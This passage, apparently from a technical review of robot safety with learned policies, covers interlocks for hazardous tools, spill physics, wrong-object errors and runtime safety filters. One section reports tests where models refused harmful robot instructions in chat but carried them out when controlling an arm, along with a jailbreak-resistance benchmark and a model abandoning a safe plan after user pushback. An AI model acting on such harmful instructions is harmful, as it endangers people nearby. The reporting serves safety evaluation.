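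In new layouts with the terminals in random places, the composite rule with retreat cut hazardous attempts from 11.5% to 0.5%, while completed tasks fell from 75.5% to 70.3%. A second policy, which carried a bowl, also did best with retreat. Holding instead of retreating left its hazard rate at 9.4%, the same as without a filter.

#### Where the result is weak

The filter used exact positions from the simulator, which no real recycling cell would supply. When Cao and colleagues added errors to the terminal positions with a standard deviation of 20 mm, the hazard rate for the either-terminal rule rose from 1.6% to 9.4%. An error half that size in the dimensions of the carried object raised it to 12.0%. If the filter underestimates the object's size, it overestimates the gap to both terminals, whereas separate errors in the terminal positions can partly cancel out. A robot sorting scrap would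 have to measure each piece it picked up.

The simulation also did not model electricity. At the voltage of a single cell, current cannot jump a 20 mm gap, so the hazard score includes many near misses. In one condition with a can at carrying height, contact with both terminals occurred in only 4 of 192 attempts. Waiting for contact would still be a bad strategy, because two-thirds of the hazardous events on the fixed layouts involved no contact with anything, and a contact monitor did not lower the hazard rate.

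The simplest remedy in the study was to place the terminals near bench height, which required no filter. The robot then carried its load well above them, and the load never came within 20 mm of both. A certified zone with a floor above the batteries could enforce that clearance if it allowed for the longest load hanging below the gripper. Such a zone would not help a robot that has to take the battery apart, but covering one terminal would, as long as the cover stayed on.

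### Process tools that someone has to switch on

OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* lists welding torches, cutting tools and adhesive dispensers among the common end-effectors, and chemicals, fumes, heat and radiation among the hazards. It warns that even robots with payloads as low as 3 kg can have very dangerous applications. A small arm that is too weak to hurt anyone by hitting them can still spray isocyanate paint, which can cause asthma.

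The harm from a chemical depends on the substance, the dose and where it lands. A sprayer that delivers 10 ml per second at any arm speed leaves ten times as much on each patch of skin it crosses when the arm moves at a tenth of the speed. The ISO (2025) standard for robot applications does not cover the handling of loads such as acids and molten metal.

Suppose a laser welding head is mounted on an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg. With the laser off, the head passes a worker at 0.25 m/s with 0.31 J of kinetic energy, enough for a bump if the head is blunt. The arm then parks with the nozzle aimed at the bench where the worker is loading parts. If the policy switches on a 2 kW beam for a tenth of a second, the beam delivers 200 J to a small spot, more than 600 times the kinetic energy of the moving arm. The robot has still met every motion limit, including the standstill check, which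 was a sensible condition for opening a gripper but offers no protection from this tool.

The tool's energy supply therefore needs its own interlock. The control policy can send the command to turn on the laser, but a separate safety circuit should connect the power only if the tool is pointed in a safe direction and nobody is close enough to be harmed.

#### Where the tool points

Engineers have long known how to disable a tool that points in an unsafe direction. *Method of preventing mis-emission of a laser beam in a laser robot*, an expired US patent, describes a system that uses the robot's joint angles to calculate the nozzle's angle below the horizontal and disables the laser if that angle is too shallow, for example under 45°. From a nozzle 1 m above the floor, a beam at 45° lands 1 m away and one at 10° lands 5.7 m away. The check runs whenever the robot has power, even when the arm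 is stopped. Mobility Engineering's *Safety Interlock for Angularly Misdirected Power Tool* (2003) describes a similar proposed system for torches, lasers and drills that would cut the gas or electricity when the tool pointed outside an allowed range.

Certified tool-orientation limits can do the same job if someone wires them to the tool's power supply. The setting described in Universal Robots' *Tool Direction* requires the engineer to enter the tool's angle relative to the arm, so a bent nozzle or a wrong entry would shift the real beam outside the permitted directions.

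#### Who is present

The patent's calculation leaves out the rotation of the robot's base, because turning the base does not change the slope of the beam. The laser could therefore fire whether the beam is aimed at empty floor on one side of the cell or at a worker's foot on the other. Only a sensor that detects people can distinguish the two cases. The US laser standard ANSI Z136.1, quoted in *Robots & Lasers*, requires walk-in enclosures to have floor mats, infrared sensors or similar devices that shut off the laser or close its shutter when somebody enters.

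The protected area has to cover everywhere the tool's effects can reach, which may be much farther than the arm. According to TWI's *Equipment for running a laser for materials processing*, all lasers used for this work are Class IV, the most hazardous class, and the cell needs shielding that blocks scattered light as well as the direct beam. Paint mist can drift past a light curtain and hang in the air after the nozzle closes. The interlock on a paint-spraying robot should also check that the extraction fan is running and keep the door locked until the air has cleared.

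These interlocks need evidence of reliability just as motion limits do. DGUV (2017) reports on a laser safety system that uses optical monitoring. An outside company built it to performance level c, one level below the motion limits of ABB and Universal Robots. Universal Robots' *Risk Assessment* requires additional safeguarding where the arm's built-in functions cannot sufficiently reduce the risks from a hazardous tool or process.

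Another precaution in conventional welding cells, the dry run, works poorly with learned policies. Under rules printed in the trade magazine Trailer/Body Builders, trained staff first run the program with the arc off to check the path. This works because the program will repeat the same path with the arc on. A learned policy may take a different path once the arc is lit, because glare and smoke change its camera images. After the dry run, a trained observer with an enabling switch watches the real weld from inside the robot's space while the robot moves at no more than 250 mm/s. That speed limit protects the observer from the arm but not from the arc's light or fumes.

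## Task errors: wrong object, wrong place, spilled contents

A task error is a correctly executed movement that does the wrong thing, such as handling the wrong object or pouring in the wrong place. Sheaths, cooling racks and interlocks deal with loads and tools that are dangerous in themselves, but a robot that makes a task error can also injure people with ordinary household objects.

### What counts as a task error

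A robot can make a task error while staying within every motion limit. For example, a kitchen robot asked to descale a kettle with vinegar might pick up the bleach beside the vinegar and pour it into the kettle. If the arm instead swings wide and hits a cupboard, that is a motion fault, which a zone limit might stop. If the bottle slips as the fingers close, that is a grasp failure.

A robot asked to put vinegar in a kettle might pour in bleach by mistake. The next cup of tea would be just as poisonous if the person had asked for bleach, but the remedy would be different. The robot can refuse a harmful instruction to use bleach, but a request for vinegar gives it no reason to refuse. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to risk, similarly separates whether a goal is acceptable from the conditions under which a robot can pursue it safely. Its six possible responses include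 proceeding with explicit safeguards and handing over to a person.

A robot can follow the words of an instruction and still make a task error by doing something the person didn't want. For example, when told to put a hot pan down, it might set the pan on a power cable.

### How task errors reach people

| Error | Example | How it injures someone | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | Bleach instead of vinegar in the kettle | Someone drinks the tea | The next time the kettle boils |
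| Wrong place | Hot pan on a power cable | The insulation melts and someone touches the wire | Minutes to weeks later |
| Wrong order | Raw chicken, then salad, on the same unwashed board | Food poisoning | Hours to days after the meal |
| Wrong amount | Coffee poured past the brim | A scald, or a slip on the wet floor | At once, or until someone mops it up |
| Damage to a bystander object | The arm knocks over a glass behind the tap | Someone treads on a splinter | Until someone sweeps it up |

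In most of these cases, the injury happens after the robot has finished its task. The robot's last chance to prevent the injury is usually just before it lets go of the object or starts to pour. After that, prevention depends on somebody noticing the mistake.

A mistake in the order of steps is especially hard to notice because the result can look right. If the robot chops both the chicken and the lettuce before washing the board, the kitchen ends up just as clean as if the robot had washed the board in between. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends that planning software account for hazards that arise between the starting state and the goal. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) makes the related point that actions that are safe one at a time can form a dangerous sequence.

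*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models in conversation and in control of robots, includes a laboratory example. The lab's procedures reserve the reagent fridges for media, buffers and kits, and require biological cultures to go in a separate store. In one episode, the model planning for the arm switched to an unsafe plan the first time the user pushed back. If an arm were to put a culture among the kits, a technician might not find it for days.

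Motion limits come closer to preventing damage to bystander objects than to preventing other task errors. A zone can keep the arm away from a fixed shelf of glasses, but not from a glass that someone has just left by the sink.

### The mechanics of a spill

When an arm carrying a cup brakes, the liquid keeps moving and piles up against the front wall. Under a steady deceleration a, the surface tilts by

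θ = arctan(a/g)

and rises at the wall by R × a/g, where R is the cup's radius. Stopping from 0.25 m/s in 0.1 s is a deceleration of 2.5 m/s². It tilts the liquid by about 14° and raises it by 1 cm at the wall of a cup 8 cm across.

| Stop | Deceleration | Tilt of the liquid | Rise at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s in 0.5 s | 0.5 m/s² | 3° | 2 mm |
| 0.25 m/s in 0.1 s | 2.5 m/s² | 14° | 1.0 cm |
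| 1.0 m/s in 0.3 s | 3.3 m/s² | 19° | 1.4 cm |
| 2.0 m/s in 0.1 s | 20 m/s² | 64° | 8.2 cm |

These are steady values, and liquid overshoots them when it starts to move suddenly. In a cup this size, it sloshes back and forth about three times a second, so a 0.1 s stop pushes it for about a third of a cycle. That is enough to raise the peak from 1 cm to about 1.5 cm.

A speed limit reduces sloshing when the arm stops. A rough calculation gives a peak wave height of about 2 cm for a stop from 0.25 m/s and under 1 cm from 0.1 m/s, however abrupt the stop. But the calculation assumes that the liquid was still beforehand. A learned policy that makes small corrections about three times a second could build up a larger wave, even at low speed, because the corrections would be in time with the sloshing.

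Braking more gently also reduces spills, but stopping from 0.25 m/s in 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s adds about 0.69 m to the protective separation distance. A lid helps without adding to this distance.

Tilting the cup has the same effect as braking. If the coffee is 1 cm below the rim, it spills at a tilt of 14° even when the arm is still, so an orientation limit of 15° would not prevent the spill. Tilt also adds to the slope that braking gives the coffee's surface, which is 14° at 2.5 m/s². A cup that leans forward by 10° during that braking needs 1.8 cm of room below the rim, not counting any overshoot. A skilled waiter cancels the slope by tipping the front of the cup up while slowing down, but a robot with a 10° orientation limit could not tip it far enough to cancel all 14°.

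The arm can also empty the cup with almost no tool-point speed. Suppose the engineer has set the tool point at the cup's lip and the wrist turns the cup around it at 30° per second. The cup goes from upright to horizontal in 3 s while the tool point stays still and the base of a 10 cm cup moves at about 0.05 m/s. If the controller can tie its orientation limit to a zone, an engineer could allow tilting only over a sink or tray. The robot could still pour too much, but only over the sink or tray.

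To pour the right amount, a robot must stop at the right moment. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that monitors a task and plans its steps. It reports 91.3% accuracy at finding moments such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 s. At 50 ml per second, pouring for an extra 0.96 s adds 48 ml and raises the level in the 8 cm cup by nearly 1 cm. That takes up the space the coffee would need to slosh without spilling the next time the arm brakes.

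### Why learned policies choose the wrong object

In the *Spa-Bench* tests described earlier, policies given unfamiliar instructions failed mainly by choosing the wrong object. One reason is that a policy can learn to recognise the scene and largely ignore the instruction.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language-action models familiar scenes from the simulated LIBERO tasks with new but equally feasible instructions, such as picking up an object that had only been in the background during training. They also repeated the original tasks with no instruction.

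| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task, with instruction: completed | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| Original task, no instruction: completed | 69.1% | 18.5% | 51.7% |
| New instruction: touched the named object | 4.7% | 28.8% | 30.8% |
| New instruction: completed | 0.4% | 9.6% | 13.2% |
| New instruction: completed the original task instead | 78.6% | 45.0% | 60.9% |

So π0.5, the best of the three at following the new instructions, was more than four times as likely to complete the old task as the one it was given. The movements were competent, but they carried out the wrong task. The high scores in the first row hid this problem because most LIBERO scenes were each paired with their own task, so a policy could tell what to do from the picture. In the one group of tasks where the scene stayed the same and only the instruction changed, removing the instruction cut success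 to about 10% or less for all three models.

#### Pictures that outweigh words

Fang and colleagues explain the failures with Bayes' rule. For an action a, a camera image o and an instruction l,

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) × P(l | a, o)

The robot's choice of action depends on how likely the action is given the picture alone and how well the instruction fits it. Suppose a policy was trained on 100 demonstrations of lifting the vinegar in a certain kitchen for every one of lifting the oil. Given the picture alone, the odds are 100 to 1 that the robot will reach for the vinegar. If the word "oil" shifts those odds towards the oil by only a factor of 10, they are still 10 to 1 for the vinegar.

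The team also tested π0.5 on a real Franka arm. In most scenes, they trained it on 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of two others. With three identical cups in a row, it touched the correct cup in 20% of trials when the instruction named one of the less familiar positions and 30% when it named the other. There were only ten trials per instruction, so these figures are rough.

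Removing the familiar task's object from the scene raised the average rate of touching the correct object from 39% to 64% and doubled task completion from 20% to 40%. Adding demonstrations of the neglected tasks also helps. When placing a cup in a basket, the real arm succeeded in 0 out of 10 attempts with no demonstrations, 2 with one demonstration, and 8 with two.

A third remedy changes how the robot uses the policy. The researchers run it alongside a version that has only the images, and exaggerate the difference that the instruction makes:

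a = a_image + ω (a_full − a_image)

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary policy. Raising it to 1.5 increased π0.5's completion rate for the new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced how often it completed the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. The robot was still more likely to do the old task than the new one. If ω is too high, the movements become inaccurate.

#### Familiar movements and missing instructions

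An instruction can also mislead a policy by triggering a memorised movement. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) cites an experiment in which replacing π0.5's internal representation of the instruction with that of another task sent the arm to the other task's object. The arm may then go to where that object usually stands. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the policy still closed the gripper where the bottle had been. If someone has rearranged a kitchen shelf, the robot could pick up the wrong bottle in the same way.

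*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports that a policy given a string of random letters as its instruction still put the salad dressing in the basket. The paper argues that a robot should stay still by default if it has no instruction or cannot carry it out in the current scene. Adding a sentence to that effect to the prompt was not enough, and training a policy on examples of doing nothing taught it only to recognise the surface features of inputs that call for no action.

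Holding still would also be a sensible response to an ambiguous instruction. A person asked for "the bottle" when there are two would ask which one. A policy that outputs only movements cannot ask, so it reaches for one of them.

#### No notion of consequence

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded movements. A demonstrator who puts a pan down beside a cable may have avoided the cable on purpose, but the recording shows only where the pan went. If every training kitchen had a clear worktop, the policy could not learn from the data to tell a cable from a pattern in the surface.

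Models learn from text that hot pans melt cables, but *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* argues that such knowledge transfers poorly to physical interaction, and that a model can classify an action as sensible when its real consequences are unsafe.

### What a success rate leaves out

Current robots succeed at some tasks nearly every time. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the model of that name as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid robot running it picked and packed car parts with a 96% success rate, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). A Chinese report on the same trial, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), adds that the robot took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and put them in the matching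 containers.

The rates vary widely between tasks. The table also includes figures for the same model from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), and for its predecessor, Gemini Robotics 2, from humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The tests used different robots and conditions.

| Task | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and packing car parts | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 96% |
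| Closing a toolbox lid | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Gemini Robotics 2 | 92% |
| Taking down a hanging mug | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% |
| General pick and place | Gemini Robotics 2 | 74% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% |

For safety, the kinds of failure in the other 4% of the car-part operations matter more than the 96% success rate. A bracket left in the bin delays the line. A bracket dropped on the floor could trip someone, and a similar-looking bracket in the wrong container could end up in a car. Each of these failures would lower the success rate by the same amount. If the 96% applies to each bracket separately and a kit contains ten, about a third of the kits would have at least one failure.

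凤凰网科技 notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 87% to 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would narrow to between 95% and 97%.

A successful attempt can also be unsafe. SafeVLA-Bench, a benchmark described in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), checks whether a simulated robot follows a set of safety rules throughout a task. Tabletop policies that completed more than 90% of their tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. They failed in fewer than 10% of episodes, so at least 8% of all episodes were both successful and unsafe. In the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa, 38% to 56% of successful attempts broke at least one rule. All these attempts would count as good ones in a success rate, although breaking a rule in a simulator does not mean that a person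 would have been hurt.

### Tests of whether models recognise danger

*Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on the first model in the series, distinguishes two kinds of robot safety. Physical action safety covers obstacle avoidance, workspace bounds and contact forces, which motion limits and power and force limiting largely address. Semantic action safety means respecting physical safety constraints in open-ended, unstructured surroundings, and the ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models understand enough to do that.

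*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first of these benchmarks. Some of its questions come from records of real injuries, and others pair an image with a situation, such as a robot chef preparing a meal for a waiting customer. The paper also describes giving models a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. A model drafts the rules from examples of undesirable situations and can then amend them, which improved agreement with the benchmark's answers.

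Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues followed with ASIMOV-2.0 in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). It tests, for example, whether a model understands that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand a child a hot cup of coffee. They found that models had weaknesses with images and video and in keeping within the robot's physical limits. Smaller models and models given less computing time typically did worse, which is a problem because a robot has little time to respond before a cup tips over.

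The newest addition, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, contains hundreds of unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. Google DeepMind reports that its Gemini 4 Argon model resists 99.5% of such attacks, up from 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. 凤凰网科技 treats these figures as scores on the new benchmark, but EconoTimes notes that the company did not say the 99.5% came from it. A different model moved the arm at Mercedes-Benz. The test covers deliberate trickery, while most task errors would begin with an honest request.

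Jindal and colleagues hope that closing the gaps will let AI systems meet standards such as ISO 13849, which defines the performance levels for motion limits. AI systems are still far from meeting them. A model that handled 99.5% of dangerous situations correctly and met one an hour would fail every 200 hours on average, 5,000 times as often as performance level d allows.

*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) has a model act in simulated homes, whereas all the benchmarks above ask it questions. After every step, it checks for harmful conditions, such as an object resting on a particular target, a stove in a certain state or the tip of a tool inside an electrical outlet. An episode counts as harmful if the condition held at any point, even if the robot stopped or refused afterwards, so a pan that rested briefly on a cable would still count. The benchmark also includes harmless versions of the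 scenes to identify models that avoid danger by refusing everything.

### Naming a hazard and avoiding it

A model that can describe a danger often fails to avoid it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports a comparison in simulation in which seven leading models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions when a user asked in text. The rate fell to 25% when the models wrote programs to control the robot, and to 18–19% when they commanded the gripper's position or the joint angles directly.

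Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, examined the same gap on a real robot arm controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The three instructions were to put vitamins in the kids' snack bowl, chocolate on a cat's platter and a knife in a toy basket. The model never refused and attempted the task in all 15 trials. It succeeded in four, three with the vitamins and one with the chocolate. The other 11 attempts failed because the robot was clumsy.

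Grover then showed the model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 times, naming the harm each time, and accepted all 15 harmless alternatives, such as putting the knife on a cutting board.

The model's notes while acting were mostly about mechanics. Across 464 calls to the model, 95% of the notes mentioned grasping and only three mentioned the harm. Once, the notes included a plan to check that no cats were around before delivering the chocolate, but the model never checked. Of its 44 cautious sentences, 42 were about the robot's own motion, such as raising the gripper to avoid dragging the blade.

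The four harmful outcomes occurred even though the control software limited the arm's speed and reach and the arm ran at a quarter of its normal speed. The software's limits were not certified.

Other tests show that a refusal rate from one set-up is a poor guide to another. RoboHarm is a set of five unsafe tasks described in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026). By Grover's account, GPT-6 Astra refused only 2 of 100 RoboHarm instructions on a real robot and carried out 17 of 20 attempts to stab a baby doll. Yet *Inspect Robots* (2026), which used four of the same tasks, reports that Astra and three other models refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials.

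These experiments used harmful instructions, so they measure task errors only indirectly. They probably understate the difficulty, because the words "knife" and "toy basket" reveal the hazard. An instruction to put the pan down does not mention the cable, so the model would have to notice it. Asking the model beforehand whether it would carry out the instruction would not help much, because putting a pan down is a reasonable request.

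## Runtime checks that take the objects into account

A runtime check evaluates the robot's movements instead of its instructions. It runs between the learned policy and the robot controller, compares each commanded movement with a model of the nearby objects, and changes or rejects the dangerous ones. The filter for battery terminals worked this way, but it took exact positions from a simulator. A real kitchen robot has to work out what is around it from camera images.

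Adding a safety rule to a vision-language-action model's instruction is simpler but unreliable. The rule can have little effect on the robot's movements because the training data rarely paired such rules with safe behaviour, according to *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026).

### Keeping the arm away from one object

Suppose the robot has to avoid a glass beside the sink. Let h be the gap between the arm and a safety boundary around the glass, so that h is positive outside the boundary and zero on it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

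dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the gap changes and α is a constant that the engineer chooses. Even if the arm closes in as fast as the rule permits, the gap shrinks as h = h₀e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an introduction to the method, covers the use of such functions to verify and enforce safety.

With α = 10 per second, the arm may approach the glass at up to 0.5 m/s from 5 cm away but only 0.1 m/s from 1 cm away. The rule limits only motion toward the glass. If the policy commands 0.3 m/s at 45° to the glass from 1 cm away, the filter reduces the approach speed from 0.21 to 0.10 m/s and leaves the sideways speed at 0.21 m/s. In general, the filter selects the permitted command closest to the policy's. The arm can therefore move around the glass, whereas a protective stop would halt it in front of the glass.

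In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) built such a filter for π0.5, one of the vision-language-action models described earlier. A vision-language model names the object to avoid, a detector finds it in the camera images, and software fits an ellipsoid to it using depth measurements. Five more ellipsoids enclose the gripper, wrist and forearm. Each has its own barrier condition, because the forearm can knock over a glass that the gripper has cleared. If the object moves, a tracker updates the position of the object's ellipsoid.

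In the simulated tests, the object either stood still or moved at 50 mm/s. When it moved, it went in a circle, back and forth, or 50, 150 or 300 mm before stopping. Each system ran 624 episodes in each of these six conditions, and the table gives the averages. AEGIS is an earlier filter that covers only the end of the arm. OSCBF models the whole arm as spheres and corrects the motor torques.

| | Object disturbed | Task completed | Completed without disturbing it |
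|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65.62% | 62.93% | 29.35% |
| OSCBF | 48.96% | 65.17% | 41.88% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 62.55% | 44.90% |
| Multi-link filter | 27.27% | 61.38% | 50.43% |

The multi-link filter more than halved the disturbances. The small fall in completed tasks and the filter's lead over AEGIS in the last column could both be due to chance. According to the table, the share of episodes in which the robot did not disturb the object but failed its task rose from 5% to 22%. The policy gets no signal that the filter has changed its commands, so it may keep trying to move along a route that the filter keeps blocking.

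A disturbance meant a shift of more than 1 mm, which is a strict test. Counting only episodes in which the robot touched the object, the rate fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. On a real SO-101 arm, with somebody carrying a bottle or box across its path, the arm touched the object in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the placement in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

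Better perception would prevent only some of the disturbances. When the object moved 300 mm, giving the filter the object's exact shape and motion lowered the disturbance rate from 22.44% to 18.43%. The five ellipsoids do not cover the elbow or upper arm, and none represents the load, so a long knife could reach past the protected volume.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The barrier condition guarantees that the arm stays outside the boundary only if the robot always has a command that satisfies the condition. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) argues that engineers often assume such a command exists instead of checking against the robot's real limits. Without that check, the guarantee is only that the robot is safe if some controller can keep it safe.

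If the glass is fixed and the arm can stop at once, standing still always satisfies the condition. This may not be enough if the object is moving towards the arm. Agarwal's tracker updates the object's position every five control steps, or 0.25 s. In that time, an object at 50 mm/s moves 12.5 mm and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.4 m. The filter's equations leave out the object's speed. When no command satisfies all five conditions, the software sends the policy's original command to the arm. Agarwal therefore treats the fall in collisions as an experimental result and claims no guarantee for moving objects.

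*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that does not rely on a learned model of danger. Before each movement, the software samples joint positions in a region around the arm's current position, tests each for collisions in a simulated copy of the scene, and trims the unsafe parts of the region until a statistical test passes. It then shortens the policy's movement to fit inside the remaining region.

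A real xArm7 with an obstacle in its usual path hit something in all 25 runs without the safeguard and in none of 25 with it. The success rate fell from 52% to 44% with the safeguard, and successful runs took 97 s instead of 54 s. When the statistical test does not pass in time, the arm moves towards the middle of the candidate region. In simulation, stopping instead lowered the success rate from 66% to 44%, because the arm got stuck near obstacles. Retreating also worked better than holding still in the battery study.

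The guarantee is that, with a chosen level of confidence, at most 2% of the region's volume is unsafe, so collisions are still possible. By the paper's formula, 99.5% confidence needs about 2,100 samples (taking natural logarithms), but the listed setting is 1,024. The guarantee also depends on the simulated copy containing every obstacle in the right place. Beaudin and colleagues leave moving people and spilled liquids to future work because both would need a fast test for whether a position is unsafe.

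### Risk maps for what the robot carries

A filter that keeps the arm at least 2 cm from a laptop still lets the arm carry a full cup half a metre above the keyboard. The forbidden region therefore has to depend on what the arm is carrying, as in the example of the cup of water and the dry sponge.

To build such regions, Brunke and colleagues use software that combines 50 to 200 photographs with depth measurements into a three-dimensional map and labels the objects. A language model, GPT-4o, then answers questions about each pair of carried item and mapped object, such as whether water may pass above a laptop. If the answer is no, the software extends the laptop's shape upwards into a column, and a barrier condition keeps the gripper out of it. If the model marks an object as needing caution, the software lowers the permitted approach speed at a given distance from it. The model can also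 require the load to stay upright.

A person steered the arm along five paths for each load, with this filter, with one that only prevented collisions, and with no filter. The table gives the average share of time in which the arm broke at least one rule.

| Load and surroundings | No filter | Collision filter | Object-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup of water, laptop and books | 59.40% | 41.90% | 0% |
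| Lit candle, laptop and books | 65.21% | 51.33% | 0% |
| Lit candle, balloons and paper towel | 50.33% | 49.89% | 0% |
| Knife, balloons and paper towel | 49.07% | 30.85% | 0% |

The zeros show only that the filter enforced its rules, including those the language model generated, not that the rules were right or complete. On a separate set of more than 50 constraints, the model found 99% of the correct ones, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. Asking for all the constraints at once instead of one pair at a time lowered these figures to 78% and 29%. The researchers had also adjusted the questions until the answers on this set were accurate enough, so accuracy could be lower on new scenes.

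In a small comparison, operators moving a bottle completed 132 tasks an hour with the filter and 120 without it, so the extra rules did not slow them down. The share of time spent breaking a rule fell from 5% to zero. The filter also worked with learned policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped a robot from placing a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove.

#### A shelf between the water and the laptop

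A column above the laptop forbids the same space whether or not a shelf would catch the water. Lee and colleagues replace the fixed column with a map of graded risk. For each pair of objects, a language model supplies a severity w for each of six directions and a length σ over which the danger fades. The risk at a point is

risk = φ(A × w) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the length of the shortest unobstructed path to the object, A is the straight-line distance divided by d, and φ is a function that rises very steeply as its input approaches 1. With nothing in between, the two distances match and A is 1. An obstacle lengthens the path and reduces A.

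In one test, the cup was 0.230 m from the laptop in a straight line. A table placed between them lengthened the shortest path to 0.395 m and lowered A from 1.000 to 0.582. The longer path alone cut the calculated risk to a tenth of its original value, and including A cut it to about three millionths. Most of that drop comes from the steepness of φ, so it is not an estimate of how much water would get past the table. Path length is also a rough stand-in for the physics, because heat and smoke can travel round the edge of a table but spilled water mostly falls.

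The map's effect on planned paths varied. Lee and colleagues measured danger in a simulated kitchen using reference maps that they drew themselves and hid from the planner. For a banana carried near a hot stove, using the risk map reduced the average danger along the path from 0.275 to 0.014, on a scale from 0 to 1. For water carried near the laptop, it fell only from 0.580 to 0.408, although the path grew from 0.68 to 0.91 m. The planner weighs risk against path length, so it can still choose a risky route.

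Updating a map of 20 objects took 57 ms at a resolution of 2 cm, but asking a language model about a new pair of objects took about 2 s. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels half a metre in that time, so it would have to wait before carrying an unfamiliar object. Three language models matched human ratings of whether a pair was risky in 27, 28 and 29 of 30 cases. All three made the same mistake on one pair whose order was reversed, so checking one model's answer against another's would not have caught it.

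#### Rejecting a task or changing its route

Some tasks, such as heating a metal cup in a microwave, are unsafe whatever path the robot takes. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore have a vision-language model first decide whether to reject the task. If the model accepts the task, it selects from a short list of functions, such as "avoid above", and names the two objects concerned. The software turns each choice into a risk region and bends the robot's path around it, taking the size of the load into account.

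The simulated tasks were moving coffee past a laptop, opening a drawer near a plant and transferring raw steak that might drip. The robot completed 60% of coffee runs, 80% of drawer runs and 58% of steak runs without entering a hazardous region, compared with 10%, 0% and 0% using ordinary obstacle avoidance. On a real Panda arm, it safely completed five of five coffee runs and four of five steak runs, compared with one of five for each task using obstacle avoidance. The programmed paths left little room for the errors a learned policy might add.

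These tests used GPT-4o. With the list of functions, it rejected all 96 tasks that it should have rejected and none of the other 183. Without the list, it wrongly rejected 127 of the 183. With the list, GPT-4o's rate of missed hazards fell from 25.0% to 7.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0.7% to 23.6% and GPT-6's rose from 2.5% to 3.8%. An installer who switches to a newer model would therefore have to repeat the tests, even if the new model is more capable overall.

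### Predicting the next second

A cup sliding out of a robot's fingers is hard to describe as a forbidden region. Tabbara and colleagues give toppling, spilling and unstable stacking as examples of failures that do not reduce to a fixed distance. A predictive monitor instead estimates what will happen if the robot carries out a command, and intervenes if the outcome looks dangerous.

One way to define danger is to look for the point after which nothing can prevent a failure. Let h(s) be negative when state s is already a failure, such as spilled sweets, and positive otherwise. The value of a state is

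V(s) = min{h(s), max over actions of V(next state)}

V is the smallest margin the robot will reach even if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A negative V means that a failure has happened or is unavoidable, so the monitor has to act while V is still positive.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) learned such a value from camera images and tested it with an open bag of Skittles. The cameras could not show exactly where the sweets were inside the bag. When a person steering the arm tried to pull the bag up sharply by its closed end, the filter took over and prevented the pull. Tabbara and colleagues extended the method to let users state the rule in words. Their filter reduced violations, but it generalized only partly to rules it had not been trained on.

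#### How WAtcher works

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that can also generate video. The policy proposes 16 commands, covering about a second, and then predicts how the scene would look after the robot carried them out. A separate small network, Safe-Guard, computes a risk score from the current and predicted images, the arm's state and the commands. If the score reaches a threshold, the arm backs away and the policy proposes a new movement. The check adds 32 ms to each decision.

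To train it, the researchers altered successful demonstrations, for example by lowering the arm into the table or loosening the grip during transport, and recorded what happened. This produced 25,434 labelled examples, of which 7,392 were hazardous. Only 126 of those involved a sharp object near a hand or an animal.

Safe-Guard rejected nearly the same share of commands as a collision check given the exact shape and position of everything in the simulator. The table shows how many of 400 trials were hazardous, grouped by what went wrong first.

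| | Unwanted contact | Drop or lost support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 52 | 56 | 108 |
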